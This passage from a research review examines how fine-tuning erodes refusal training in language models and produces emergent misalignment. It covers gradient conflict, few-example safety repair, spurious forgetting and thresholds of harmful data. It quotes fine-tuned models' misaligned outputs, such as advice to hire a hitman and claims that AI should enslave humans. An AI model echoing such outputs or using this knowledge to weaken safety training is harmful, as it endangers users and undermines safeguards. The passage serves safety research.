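In the same study, as three models trained on benign data, their weights moved steadily towards those of the unsafe versions but hardly moved against the direction of further safety training. In a test on Qwen3-8B, the unsafe direction alone separated the highest-risk and lowest-risk fifths by 64.5 points, compared with 20.9 for the safe direction alone. So benign examples seem to do harm mainly by resembling examples that teach compliance, and less by reversing refusal training.

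### Drift with nothing to resist it

The balance view could hold even if the low-conflict sets were free of conflict. Guo and colleagues ranked only the new data, which does not show whether the refusals and helpful answers in the original training were in balance. If they were, then once a customer fine-tunes without the refusals, nothing pushes the weights back, and even data that do not oppose refusal at first can move them away from the old balance.

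Suppose the refusal margin is 4 − u², where u is a weight that starts at zero, and the new data push u upwards at a constant rate of 1. At the start, a small change in u does not affect the margin, so the new data and the refusal examples do not conflict. But u keeps growing, and when it reaches 2 the margin is zero. If refusal examples had stayed in the data, weighted equally with the new data, their opposing push would have grown with u and stopped it at about 1.75, where the margin is still 0.9.

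This reply is sound, but a defender who relies on it gives up the prediction that most clearly set the balance view apart, which is that the direction of the new gradients decides the damage. The collapse in the example did not require any opposition during the original training, and the forgetting and curvature views predict the same drift. The defender can still claim that refusal was a balance.

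### Small cosines and long gradients

Even a direct measurement of the angle between the gradients for new data and refusals can mislead. Under plain gradient descent, the immediate effect of a training step on refusals depends on the inner product of the two gradients, which is the cosine of that angle multiplied by both their lengths. Suppose refusals depend on a single direction, and a new example's gradient has a component of −1 along it. If the whole gradient has length 1, the cosine is −1. If the gradient also has large components for style and subject matter, so that its length is 50, the cosine is only −0.02, but the immediate damage to refusals is the same.

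A consistently negative cosine, like the one Yi and colleagues measured when a quarter of the data was harmful, is evidence of conflict. But a cosine near zero does not rule conflict out, because refusals may well depend on a few directions, as the Fisher measurements suggest.

Length alone is no better a guide, since a gradient of length 50 may have no component in the sensitive direction. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* tested this on Qwen3-8B by ranking Dolly examples by risk. Training on the highest-risk fifth gave an attack success rate of 71.3% when the ranking ignored the length of each weight change, but 13.1% when it included length. With length included, the middle fifth did more harm, at 41.3%. The paper attributes the failure to short answers, which produce large weight changes without always doing more damage. The optimiser may also contribute, because Adam evens out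 differences in gradient size from one step to the next.

Conflict can also change during training. He and colleagues ranked their examples by gradients at a fixed set of weights, but Springer and colleagues describe how an initially harmless gradient can turn towards sensitive directions as the weights change. Projection methods avoid this problem by remeasuring the conflict at every step. In experiments by Alssum and colleagues, projection prevented nearly all the damage from benign mathematics training, a much larger effect than any of these teams achieved by discarding a fifth of the data at random or by gradient. The models and data differ, and projection needs stored safety examples, which the filters mostly don't need. Still, the difference suggests that much of the conflict comes from small contributions by many examples, or builds up after training begins, so a customer could not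 remove it by deleting a few bad examples in advance.

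## Is the safe behaviour erased or outweighed?

A fine-tuned model that complies with harmful requests may have lost the ability to refuse them, or it may still have that ability but favour complying. Suppose an aligned model refuses a request when its refusal margin is above zero, and the margin is 2 for a bank-robbery request and −6 for a recipe request. If fine-tuning lowers both margins by 4, the model complies with both requests, but the margins still differ by 8. The refusal has been outweighed, and raising both margins by 3 restores it while the model still complies with the recipe request. If fine-tuning instead lowers only the robbery margin, to −6, it erases the difference between the requests. Raising both margins equally until the model refuses the robbery request then makes it refuse the recipe request too.

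If the balance view is right, refusal is outweighed, so its internal signal should survive and a small intervention should restore refusal. Guo and colleagues also expect this, but because they locate the damage near the network's output. The strong forgetting that Cao and colleagues describe would erase that signal, and relearning refusal should then take about as much training as learning it did. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers need to know how a restored model treats harmless requests, and how quickly a model without earlier safety training would learn from the same examples.

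### Ten refusals, or one

Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 on 100 benign examples, and found that training on ten safety examples then brought the attack success rate back to 0% in both models. After fine-tuning on 5,000 benign examples, 50 safety examples were enough. With the settings they report, training on those 50 examples took about 35 steps, compared with 1,250 steps of benign training at five times the learning rate.

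The repair mostly left other abilities intact. Accuracy on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, fell from 66.5% to 55.8% in one Llama model and from 78.6% to 65.5% in one Qwen model, but every other score changed by less than five points. These tests usually compare the probabilities of fixed answers, so a model could pass them and still refuse the same questions in conversation. A model that refuses everything also has an attack success rate of 0%, and Guo and colleagues do not report how often the repaired models refused harmless requests.

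Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, went further and repaired models with a single refusal. They first fine-tuned the models on either 100 harmful examples or a benign set of dialogue summaries. They then trained them for ten passes on one example, a question about how to bypass system security checks followed by a refusal of two short sentences. The table shows attack success rates.

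| Model | Original | After harmful data | Repaired | After dialogue summaries | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% | 30.9% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% | 45.2% | 18.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% | 33.9% | 10.3% |

Each model returned to roughly its own earlier level of safety, ending slightly safer. Mistral still complied with about one harmful request in six, whereas a blanket habit of refusing should have brought it to zero along with Llama. This suggests that the example brought back an existing policy. The models' summaries were also as good as before the repair, so they had not started refusing ordinary work. Even after 1,000 harmful examples, the compliance rates following repair were 0.0%, 17.0% and 10.6%.

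The repair drew on more information than one example contains, however, because the researchers chose that example from 256 candidates. Their search favoured examples whose repaired model behaved like the original on harmful prompts. The choice affected the result in Llama-2-7B-Chat, where a refusal about illegal activity reduced attack success from 95.2% to 0.6%, but one about malware reduced it only to 16.4%.

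Zhang and colleagues attribute the quick recovery to the shape of the safety gradient. In Llama 3.1, 20 directions accounted for 92% of the squared size of the gradient from a single refusal. This is partly expected, because each token adds only one direction to a weight matrix's gradient and a short example has few tokens. The overlap between examples is more informative. On a scale from 0 to 1, the main directions for a single general refusal overlapped with those for the whole set by 0.83 to 0.88 in Llama 3.1, and by 0.89 to 0.94 in Mistral and Qwen. Different refusals therefore push the weights in much the same way, so one can have much the same effect as many.

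This would also help a model that had never learned to refuse. Neither study fine-tuned a model without safety training on the same few examples, so neither shows how much less training relearning takes than learning for the first time.

### What survives inside the model

A network normally converts only the state after its last layer into word scores. The logit lens applies the same conversion to the state after every layer, which gives a rough picture of how an answer takes shape. Guo and colleagues used it on harmful prompts at the position where the answer begins. At each layer, they compared the highest score among a list of refusal words with the highest among a list of compliance words.

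In the model trained on 10,000 extra safety examples, the refusal score grew through the late layers and exceeded the compliance score near the output. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, the refusal score still grew through the middle and late layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and higher and stayed above it. Guo and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning overrides the refusal signal without erasing it.

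The result fits that conclusion but does not establish it. Word probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so a higher refusal score does not make refusal more likely if the other scores rise by the same amount. A better test would repeat the measurement on harmless prompts. If the refusal score rose just as much for a recipe request, the increase would not be a response to harm.

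Guo and colleagues also made the fine-tuned Llama models begin their answers with a phrase such as "I'm sorry". Without further training, this lowered attack success from 85.7% to 34.9% in the model with 256 extra safety examples, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the one with 10,000. They argue that a fixed phrase adds no knowledge about safety, so that knowledge must still be in the model. But Qi and colleagues got much the same effect by giving an apology to the base version of Llama-2-7B, which had no safety training. The difference between the two fine-tuned models is better evidence, since the phrase removed 96% of unsafe answers in the model with more safety training and only 59% in the other.

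The same caution applies to signs that a model still recognises harm. Cao and colleagues found that harmful requests remained distinguishable inside their fine-tuned models. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that models represent harmfulness and refusal along different internal directions, and that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions had minimal effect on its representation of harmfulness. This counts against the idea that models comply because they no longer recognise harm. But a model may well learn from pretraining text that robbery is harmful. Safety training mainly adds the link from recognising harm to refusing, and fine-tuning could erase that link while leaving recognition intact.

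Other measurements show more internal damage. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), harmful fine-tuning lowered the probability that a response opens with a refusal from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07 across five models. It also rotated the internal directions related to harmfulness by an average of 54.4 degrees. *RefusalGuard* (2026) finds that standard fine-tuning shifts the internal structure behind refusal, most strongly in the middle and later layers.

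These findings are compatible with the fine-tuned model still recognising harmful requests. A classifier fitted after fine-tuning could still separate harmful from harmless requests along the rotated direction. Later layers that still read the original direction would receive only 58% of the signal, because the cosine of 54.4 degrees is 0.58. The signal could therefore be present but too weak to outweigh the tendency to comply. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes a repair consistent with this explanation, writing the original model's refusal direction into the fine-tuned model's weights.

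### Forgotten facts that are still there

*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai et al., 2025) uses the term "spurious forgetting" for a skill that seems lost but comes back easily, and refusal is one of its first examples. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten identity-shifting examples reduced its safety score from 100% to 0%. Fine-tuning it again on ten harmful requests, paired with refusals the original model had written, raised the score to about 99%.

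Their main experiment used invented biographies, which gave them much better control. They trained a model on biographies of 100,000 people and taught it to answer questions about them, such as where each was born. Then they trained it on 20,000 new biographies. Within 150 steps, accuracy on questions about the original people fell from nearly 100% to around 10%.

Zheng and colleagues checked whether the old facts were gone by retraining the model on half of the old questions and testing it on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% when they retrained the model from its state after those first 150 steps, and to 96% when they retrained it from the end of training on the new people. One person's birthplace can't be worked out from another's, so the facts must have stayed in the weights.

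This test is less clean for refusal. The same response is right for different harmful requests, so retraining on ten refusals could teach the general rule from scratch. If the model then refuses new requests, that is much weaker evidence that the original behaviour survived than if it recovers facts the retraining data never mentioned.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* how training can hide facts without deleting them. They taught a small model biographies of two groups of people. The groups' details, such as home towns, came from separate lists with no entries in common. They then trained the model on new people whose details all came from the second list. Recall of the first group collapsed, partly recovered even though those people never reappeared in the data, and then slowly declined.

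Recall collapsed because of a shift that all the old facts shared. Every new answer was on the second list, so the quickest way to lower the loss was to make that whole list more probable. This pushed the first group's answers below the second list's but barely changed their order among themselves. Subtracting the average change in scores made recall of the first group almost perfect again, except for the slow decline, which came from small changes specific to each fact. The shift partly reversed during training because, once the model had learned the new people individually, a strong preference for the whole list hindered it.

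The same effect appeared in OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model. Old facts recovered when the new ones were arbitrary, such as random employers for invented people. They did not recover when the model learned who makes real products, probably because the type of product helps predict the manufacturer, so the shared shift stayed useful. In that case, removing the strongest direction from each weight update still brought back most of the old facts, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

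Benign fine-tuning may hide refusals in a similar way. The answers in Alpaca all comply with the request, so a general shift towards complying doesn't interfere with learning them, and nothing in the data trains the model to reverse it. Palit and colleagues did not study refusals, but their method could test this directly by removing the strongest direction from a benign update and checking whether the refusals return.

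Their results also limit what we can conclude from a surviving signal. The new data alone produced the shift, and the explanation doesn't require the old and new answers to have been in balance beforehand. The balance view predicts that refusal will survive but be outweighed by compliance, but ordinary interference between old and new training can produce the same result.

### Does earlier training speed up relearning?

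Psychologists have long measured what remains of a memory by how much time is saved in relearning it. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* applies much the same test to alignment, and also compares different training histories, which the recovery studies do not. Huang, Chen and Dong trained base models in three stages, first towards a behaviour, then against it, then towards it again. The stages used safe, unsafe and safe answers to test safety, and bad, good and bad advice to test emergent misalignment. For sentiment, they used film reviews, starting once with positive reviews and once with negative ones.

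The researchers varied the length of the first stage from 128 to 1,024 steps. They began the third stage only once the second had brought the model's score back to within half a percentage point of the original for safety and sentiment, and within three points for misalignment. Models with different histories therefore began the third stage with nearly the same visible behaviour. In all four settings, models with a longer first stage relearned faster.

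The trace of safety training described earlier, in Gemma-2-2B's average log-probability per token, was measured just before this third stage. The table adds the other three settings, averaged over three seeds. Values closer to zero mean the model assigned higher probability to the first-stage data.

| First-stage data | Original model | After 128 first-stage steps and reversal | After 1,024 first-stage steps and reversal |
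|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers | −1.38 | −1.15 | −1.04 |
| Bad advice | −2.33 | −2.16 | −2.14 |
| Positive reviews | −2.99 | −2.88 | −2.86 |
| Negative reviews | −3.04 | −2.92 | −2.90 |

Much of the difference from the original model may not come from the first stage, because the original model had gone through neither stage. Training on negative film reviews probably makes positive ones more likely too, since both are film reviews. The rise between 128 and 1,024 steps is a better measure of the trace. That rise is clear for safe answers, at 0.11, but only about 0.02 for the other three, and for bad advice it was not consistent across the lengths tested.

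The speed of relearning is stronger evidence that some of the earlier training survives, because relearning was faster after a longer first stage, even with the same relearning data. But what survives may not be a refusal signal. The third stage used the same kind of answers as the first, so familiarity with their wording could also have helped.

### The effect of response length

A study of emergent misalignment shows that a fast recovery can be misleading. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct alternately on risky and safe answers to the same financial questions, 6,000 of each. They tested it on 50 responses to each of eight harmless questions. After training on risky advice, the model seemed to realign within about 40 safe examples, and it then stayed aligned even when they trained it on risky advice again.

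Then they noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, the rapid realignment largely disappeared, and the realigned model could become misaligned again. They saw similar trends with medical advice. The study covers one model and does not establish how length produced the effect, but the model may have learned a longer style of answer that the judge rated as safer.

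The refusal studies are open to a similar objection. Refusals tend to be shorter than the answers in Alpaca and share a tone and an opening, so a few of them could teach a model to give brief apologies. Guo and colleagues report no control for length, and neither do Zheng and colleagues in their safety experiment. A suitable control would train the damaged model on equally short answers that aren't refusals. If attack success also fell, length or style would explain part of the recovery.

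Answer length cannot easily explain all of these results. The refusals that Zhang and colleagues compared were all a sentence or two long, but the resulting attack success rates ranged from 0% to 16.4%. The design used by Huang, Chen and Dong is less open to this explanation, because models with short and long first stages relearned from the same data. A difference in length between safe and unsafe answers could speed up relearning in general, but it would not by itself favour the models that had trained longer in the first stage.

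### Easily restored, easily lost

If a small push can restore refusal, a small push the other way can probably remove it again. In the one-number model, training on compliance data would take 5.59 units of time to reduce a margin of 4.60 to zero, but only 1.63 units for a repaired margin of 1. Before that training, a model with either margin would have an attack success rate of 0% if it always gave the likelier answer.

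Earlier training can also make unwanted behaviour easier to bring back. Huang, Chen and Dong trained models on bad advice, trained them out of it, and then trained them on bad advice again. The misalignment returned faster when the first exposure had been longer. They warn against judging alignment by behaviour alone, since a model that looks fully corrected may become misaligned again after only a few training steps on bad data.

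A company that uses ten refusals to repair a model therefore can't assume that the repaired model is as durable as the original. One test is to fine-tune the repaired model on benign data again and compare how long the two models' refusals last. Neither Guo and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues report doing this.

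## Does safety give way gradually or all at once?

If a balance of opposing gradients keeps a model safe, a small change in the data might cause a large change in behaviour. Reports of sudden failure seem to support this, but "sudden" can refer to at least three events, any of which can happen without the others. A model's measured behaviour can jump from one checkpoint to the next. Its weights or internal states can change abruptly during training. When researchers train separate models on different mixtures, misalignment may appear only above a certain share of bad data. A threshold in the measurement can also make a smooth internal change look like a jump.

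### How a smooth decline can look like a collapse

Springer and colleagues cite reports that refusals dropped sharply within five steps of benign fine-tuning, and that some models stayed stable for several steps before failing quickly. They argue that the decline would be smooth if fine-tuning reached the safety-related directions only by chance. But a stable period followed by a rapid fall would also fit a smooth curve, such as their own quartic law.

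*Navigating the Safety Landscape* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known account of a sudden collapse. Peng and colleagues took four open chat models, including Llama-2-7B-Chat, moved the weights in random directions by up to half their size, and tested each altered model with 80 harmful requests. Small movements left safety intact, but beyond a certain distance the attack success rate rose almost all at once, while general ability declined gradually from the start. They call the safe region a "safety basin" and describe fine-tuning as dragging a model out of it. In April 2026, *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* still relied on this idea to argue that one large update is more dangerous than many small ones.

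The step may partly reflect how the team measured safety. They tested 20 points along each direction, which would put neighbouring points about 5% of the weights' size apart, so even a gradual decline would look like a step if it fell within one interval. They also made the models answer deterministically and searched the answers for refusal phrases, so each request counted as either safe or unsafe. Other scoring methods gave the same pattern, but scoring a finished answer doesn't show the refusal margin shrinking before it reaches zero.

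How suddenly safety gives way can depend on how much refusal margins vary between requests. Suppose the margins of many harmful requests form a bell curve around 5, and training lowers every margin by 1 per unit of time. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the attack success rate rises from about 2.5% at time 4 to about 97.5% at time 6. If it is 2, the same rise lasts from about time 1 to time 9. The margins fall at the same speed in both cases, so a sharp collapse may mean only that the requests had similar margins.

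Measurements inside a real model also show a steady decline. *RefusalGuard* trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ten harmful examples and tracked the internal directions associated with refusal. As training went on, harmful requests activated those directions less and less, and the directions drifted steadily from where they started.

### A toy model that stopped refusing at unpredictable times

A toy experiment posted online in 2026 directly compared the margin with the behaviour. Its author, a self-described outsider to AI safety and continual learning, wrote the code with an AI assistant. The author taught a small transformer an ordinary skill and a refusal behaviour, then fine-tuned it on an unrelated task with three random seeds.

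Refusal collapsed after 210 steps in one run, 300 in another and 2,000 in the third. But the refusal margin fell smoothly in all three, starting at about 10 and halving every 40 to 150 steps.

A margin that falls in this way makes the moment of collapse hard to predict. If it halves every 100 steps, it drops from 10 to 1.25 in the first 300 steps, but only from 1.25 to 0.16 in the next 300. That close to zero, small random changes can decide when the answer switches. But refusal collapsed in two runs that ended with margins of 1.04 and 0.81, which still slightly favoured refusing, so the measured margin evidently did not fully determine the answer.

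An alert that monitored the model's internal activity and gradients went off at step 60 in every run, at least 150 steps before refusal collapsed. It came too late for the ordinary skill, whose accuracy had already fallen below 90% between steps 10 and 20. The gradient for the skill was about 300 times as long as the one for refusal, which probably explains why the skill disappeared so much sooner.

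In a control condition where the new task used a separate vocabulary, the margin still fell by about 36%, but refusal survived in two of the three runs. Testing behaviour alone would have revealed no problem in those two. The author fixed the alert rules in advance but noticed only afterwards that the margin fell smoothly, and calls that finding exploratory. The experiment shows that an unpredictable collapse doesn't require a sudden change inside the network, but a tiny network with one artificial refusal rule can't show how quickly a chat model fails.

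### Emergent misalignment

Many claims about abrupt change concern emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful data makes a model behave badly in general. Betley, Warncke and colleagues first released the original experiment in February 2025 and describe it in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They fine-tuned GPT-4o, now several generations old, on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and gave no warning about it.

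The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new coding tasks. It also gave misaligned answers 20% of the time to selected questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. For example, it suggested that a user who had had enough of her husband hire a hitman, and it said that AI should enslave humans. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. The apparent intent behind the answers therefore seems to matter.

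Emergent misalignment differs from the loss of refusals. The models trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests, while models trained to comply with such requests did not become broadly misaligned. Evidence about how one failure develops may therefore not apply to the other.

The word "emergent" is also misleading in a discussion of sudden change. The supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* uses it for behaviour that appears in larger models and that nobody could predict from smaller ones. The word does not describe how quickly the behaviour appears during training. The measurement again involves a threshold. An answer counts as misaligned only if its alignment score is below 30 out of 100, so a fall from 90 to 35 would leave the misalignment rate unchanged.

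### A narrow solution and a general one

A model trained on bad medical advice can learn to give bad advice only about medicine, or to behave badly in general. Both solutions fit the training data, because every example is medical. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner et al., 2026) investigates why models usually learn the general solution.

With ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples, their model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. To produce a narrow solution, they added a penalty for changing the model's answers on other subjects:

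loss on bad medical advice + λ × KL divergence from the original model on other subjects

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but no misaligned answers to the general test questions. A model can therefore learn the narrow solution.

The team compared the two solutions in a rank-1 LoRA, a rank-32 LoRA and a steering vector (a fixed list of numbers added to the model's internal state). To measure efficiency, they scaled the learned weights up and down and recorded the training loss at each size. The general solution reached a lower loss, usually with smaller weights.

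For stability, they mixed random noise into the learned weights:

noisy weights = √(1 − ε²) × learned weights + ε × noise

The noise is perpendicular to the learned weights, and ε sets how much is added. At every noise level, the narrow solution's loss rose more than the general solution's. Soligo and colleagues also report that the general solution affects the model's predictions on pretraining text more than the narrow one does, which suggests that the general solution uses a concept the model already had.

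One untested explanation for the general solution's lower loss is that a narrow model must distinguish medical questions from others, and occasionally fails. Suppose a general solution always gives the training answer a probability of 0.90, for a loss of 0.105. A narrow solution gives it 0.97 on 95% of the examples but only 0.05 on the rest, which it fails to recognise as medical. The narrow solution has a higher average probability, 0.92, but also a higher loss, 0.18, because the few large errors account for most of it. But language models recognise medical questions easily, so such errors may be too rare to matter.

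When the researchers removed the KL penalty and continued training, the narrow solutions became general. The penalty had been holding the weights where the data alone would not have kept them. This is the clearest example so far of opposing gradients maintaining a behaviour, and of further training undoing it once one of those gradients is removed. However, the researchers built this balance deliberately, so it does not show that ordinary safety training creates one.

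It is also a poor example of a tipping point. The weights slid towards the more efficient general solution with no sign of a barrier in between. In the earlier example with two separate minima, removing the new data did not undo the jump, but here restoring the penalty eventually brought the narrow solution back. With a weaker penalty, some models gave no misaligned answers at first but became misaligned when the team scaled up their learned weights. These models had already learned the general solution, but too weakly for it to show in their answers.

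Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a less harmful solution without using a penalty. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, some of which repeatedly raised and lowered the rate. They looked for runs that were better aligned than others despite a lower training loss. The few differences they found shrank as they tested more answers, as chance differences would. This fits the finding that the narrow solution has a higher loss, which would make training unlikely to reach it.

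It is less certain that there is only one general solution. Soligo and colleagues report that models trained on different harmful datasets share the same internal direction for misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found this only for datasets with a similar format. In an Olmo model, the directions learned from medical and financial advice had an average cosine of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had one of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made it more misaligned. There may therefore be several general solutions, depending on the data.

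### Is there a phase transition?

According to Rao and colleagues, a 2025 study by Turner and colleagues found a phase transition (an abrupt change of state, as when water freezes) between aligned and misaligned behaviour in a model with a single rank-1 LoRA. The method compares the weights at each step with those five steps earlier and five steps later. The cosine between the two differences is −1 when training moves in a straight line and +1 when it completely reverses, so an abrupt turn shows up as a spike.

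In July 2026, Rao and colleagues reported that they could not reproduce a reliable transition. In the experiment described earlier, which alternated between risky and safe financial advice, they saw a spike near step 200 of the first round. It did not recur in the next two rounds or coincide with a change in misalignment. The direction of training otherwise fluctuated, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned.

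This replication covers only one model and mainly one dataset. As written, the paper also compares the spike in the rank-1 LoRA with misalignment scores from the rank-32 version, which may be a slip but weakens the comparison. The result makes the phase transition less credible but doesn't rule it out.

The researchers who trained the narrow solutions found another reason for doubt. Their steering vectors became misaligned without the transition they had seen in LoRA models, and they suspect that it arises because LoRA trains several components at once. The two-weight model from earlier shows how this could happen. Suppose its output is the product ab, both weights start at 0.01 and the loss is (1 − ab)²/2. The product p then grows as

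dp/dt = 2p(1 − p)

The product of the two weights stays below 0.1 for about 3.5 units of time, then climbs to 0.9 in another 2.2. A single weight with the same target takes just as long to get from 0.1 to 0.9, but starting from zero it passes 0.1 almost immediately. The long delay comes only from multiplying two small numbers, so it can occur without a second minimum or a shift in the balance between opposing gradients. This does not by itself explain an abrupt turn in the weights.

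Behaviour also appears to change fairly smoothly when measured more finely. Betley and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct every ten steps during training on secure or insecure code. They sampled answers and recorded the log-probability of single words that decided an answer, such as "hitman" instead of "therapist". These log-probabilities changed quickly at first in both groups, so the insecure code cannot explain that early change. The groups separated after about 40 steps. From then on, the misaligned choices became steadily more probable in the models trained on insecure code, and levelled off or became less probable in those trained on secure code.

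The supplement nevertheless describes emergent misalignment as a distinct kind of phase transition because it behaves differently from grokking, in which a network first memorises its training data and only much later generalises. Removing weight decay, which constantly pulls the weights towards zero, usually makes grokking less likely but had no effect here. Longer training led to a plateau, with no late improvement. These results distinguish emergent misalignment from grokking, but they don't show that misalignment emerges abruptly.

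Zhang and colleagues compared misalignment with the training loss instead of the number of steps. For most combinations of model and data, misalignment rose logarithmically as the loss fell, so each halving of the loss added about the same amount of misalignment. Misalignment fluctuated somewhat, but there was no general point at which it suddenly appeared.

### How much bad data does it take?

Three teams varied the share of bad data in GPT-4o's fine-tuning set and got very different results. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, mixed correct and incorrect answers in sets of 6,000 examples. Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, also used 6,000 examples and tested five shares of incorrect answers, from 10% to 90%. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations.

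| Study | Bad data | Test questions | Share at which misalignment appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Insecure code | Ordinary | 75%, and then only mildly |
| Wang and colleagues | Subtly wrong health advice | Ordinary | 25% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Wrong financial, health and legal answers | Ordinary | Above 75% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Incorrect code | Ordinary | No effect up to 90% |
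| Dubiński and colleagues | Insecure code | Ordinary | Almost none up to 90% |
| Dubiński and colleagues | Insecure code | With a coding template | Already present at 5% |

The table does not suggest a general tipping point. Ouyang and colleagues tested nothing between 75% and 90%, so the change they saw could be gradual within that range. They warn in places that misaligned answers rise steeply with as little as 10% incorrect data, but their alignment results do not show this. In the fixed-size sets, a smaller share of bad examples also means fewer of them, so these studies cannot separate the effect of the share from the effect of the number.

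The threshold was lower in the study that trained the narrow solutions. General misalignment appeared there once a sixth of the data was bad medical advice and the rest was good advice on other subjects.

How researchers ask the questions can matter more than the share of harmful training data. When Dubiński and colleagues added the coding template to their questions, GPT-4.1's rate of misaligned answers rose from 31.2% when 20% of the training data was insecure code to 43.3% when 90% was. Without the template, the rate stayed below 2.1% at every share up to 90%. In another experiment, they trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but when the user said they were bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

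Li and colleagues offer a likely reason for this. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, questions that the original model represented as closer to the harmful training data tended to get more harmful answers after fine-tuning. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73. This figure is somewhat inflated because it uses the best layer for each model, but the pattern appeared in many layers. If misalignment spreads from the training data in this way, distant questions will show it only when the share of harmful data is higher, and a test made up of such questions will show a threshold.

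Internal measurements support this interpretation. Wang and colleagues tracked a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o, which activates on text by morally questionable characters. The feature became substantially more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, even though the misalignment score was still zero.

With the coding template, Dubiński and colleagues found that misalignment on some individual questions appeared abruptly above a certain share of insecure code. On others, it peaked and then fell as that share rose. They trained six models at each of three key shares, and the confidence intervals at the peak and the low point did not overlap. A threshold could explain the abrupt increases, but a single margin that falls steadily as bad data increases could not explain the peaks. The model may instead be learning different responses to the same cue depending on the share of insecure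 code.

Refusals seem to weaken steadily as the amount of harmful data grows. *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025) reports that the rate of harmful responses kept rising as researchers added more harmful questions and answers to the data for ordinary tasks, such as writing database queries. With 1,500 examples, the rate exceeded 50% in every model and task. Filtering out most of the examples left 392, which still raised the rate to between 20% and 50% in three models.

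### What would show a tipped balance

To show a jump between two stable states, researchers would need to raise one component's share of the training mixture in small steps and then lower it again, continuing from the latest weights and recording the refusal margin at each step. If the margin jumped at one share on the way up and returned only at a much lower share on the way down, a scoring threshold could not explain the difference. The mixture studies could not detect such a difference because they trained a fresh copy of the original model for each share.

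Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 good conversations. The models stopped giving misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but still gave them when the questions used a coding template. The order of training therefore had a lasting effect, but slow or incomplete unlearning would produce the same result.

A smooth decline that crosses a threshold therefore explains most reports of sudden failure better than a tipping point does. This is consistent with the balance view, because in the one-number model the margin also falls smoothly once the refusals are gone.

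## Can the pressure be seen before behaviour changes?

Before releasing a model, a developer would like to know how well its refusals will survive a customer's fine-tuning. The refusal rate is not enough to predict this, because two models can refuse every test request with very different margins. Even models with identical outputs can respond differently to the same training step, as the two-weight models with equal products did. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proved that no test based on outputs alone, however extensive, can guarantee that a model will stay aligned after an update. One coauthor thinks ordinary training is unlikely to produce the extreme case, but considers it important to find out whether it does.

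The proof does not show how common such models are, so output tests may still be a fair guide to models trained in the usual way. To learn more than output tests can reveal, researchers have to examine the weights or train the model a little and observe the effect.

### Susceptibility, step by step

Susceptibility is a way to estimate how a model would respond to new data without training on them. Baker and colleagues took the idea from physics, where magnetic susceptibility measures how strongly a material responds to a weak magnetic field.

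The calculation starts with a small shift in the data. A share h of the original data gives way to new data, such as Alpaca:

mixed data = (1 − h) × original data + h × new data

This changes the loss at any weights w from L(w) to L(w) + hD(w), where D(w) is the loss on the new data minus the loss on the original data.

The next step is to choose an observable φ, which can be any number that depends on the weights. For refusals, a natural choice is the average refusal margin over a list of harmful requests.

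The method then considers many settings of the weights near the trained ones, w*, instead of a single setting. Each has a probability proportional to

e^(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²)

The number nβ controls how strongly this distribution favours a low loss, and γ acts as a tether that keeps it close to the trained weights. Shifting the data multiplies each probability by e^(−nβhD), or about 1 − nβhD when h is small. Settings that do well on the new data therefore become more probable. Once the probabilities again add up to one, the average of φ has changed by

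−nβh × (average of φD − average of φ × average of D)

The part in brackets is the covariance of φ and D, which is positive if they tend to rise and fall together. Dividing by nβh gives the susceptibility:

χ = −Cov(φ, D)

A researcher can estimate this covariance by running gradient descent with added random noise around the existing model and recording φ and D along the way. If the observable is the refusal margin, the new data would lower it when the covariance is negative and raise it when the covariance is positive.

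The one-number model provides a check. If the new data are all compliance examples, D equals pz, so the covariance is p times the variance of z. With no tether and a narrow distribution, the margin falls at a rate of 1/(1 − p). This rate is 2.5 at p = 0.6 and 100 at p = 0.99, matching the earlier response formula.

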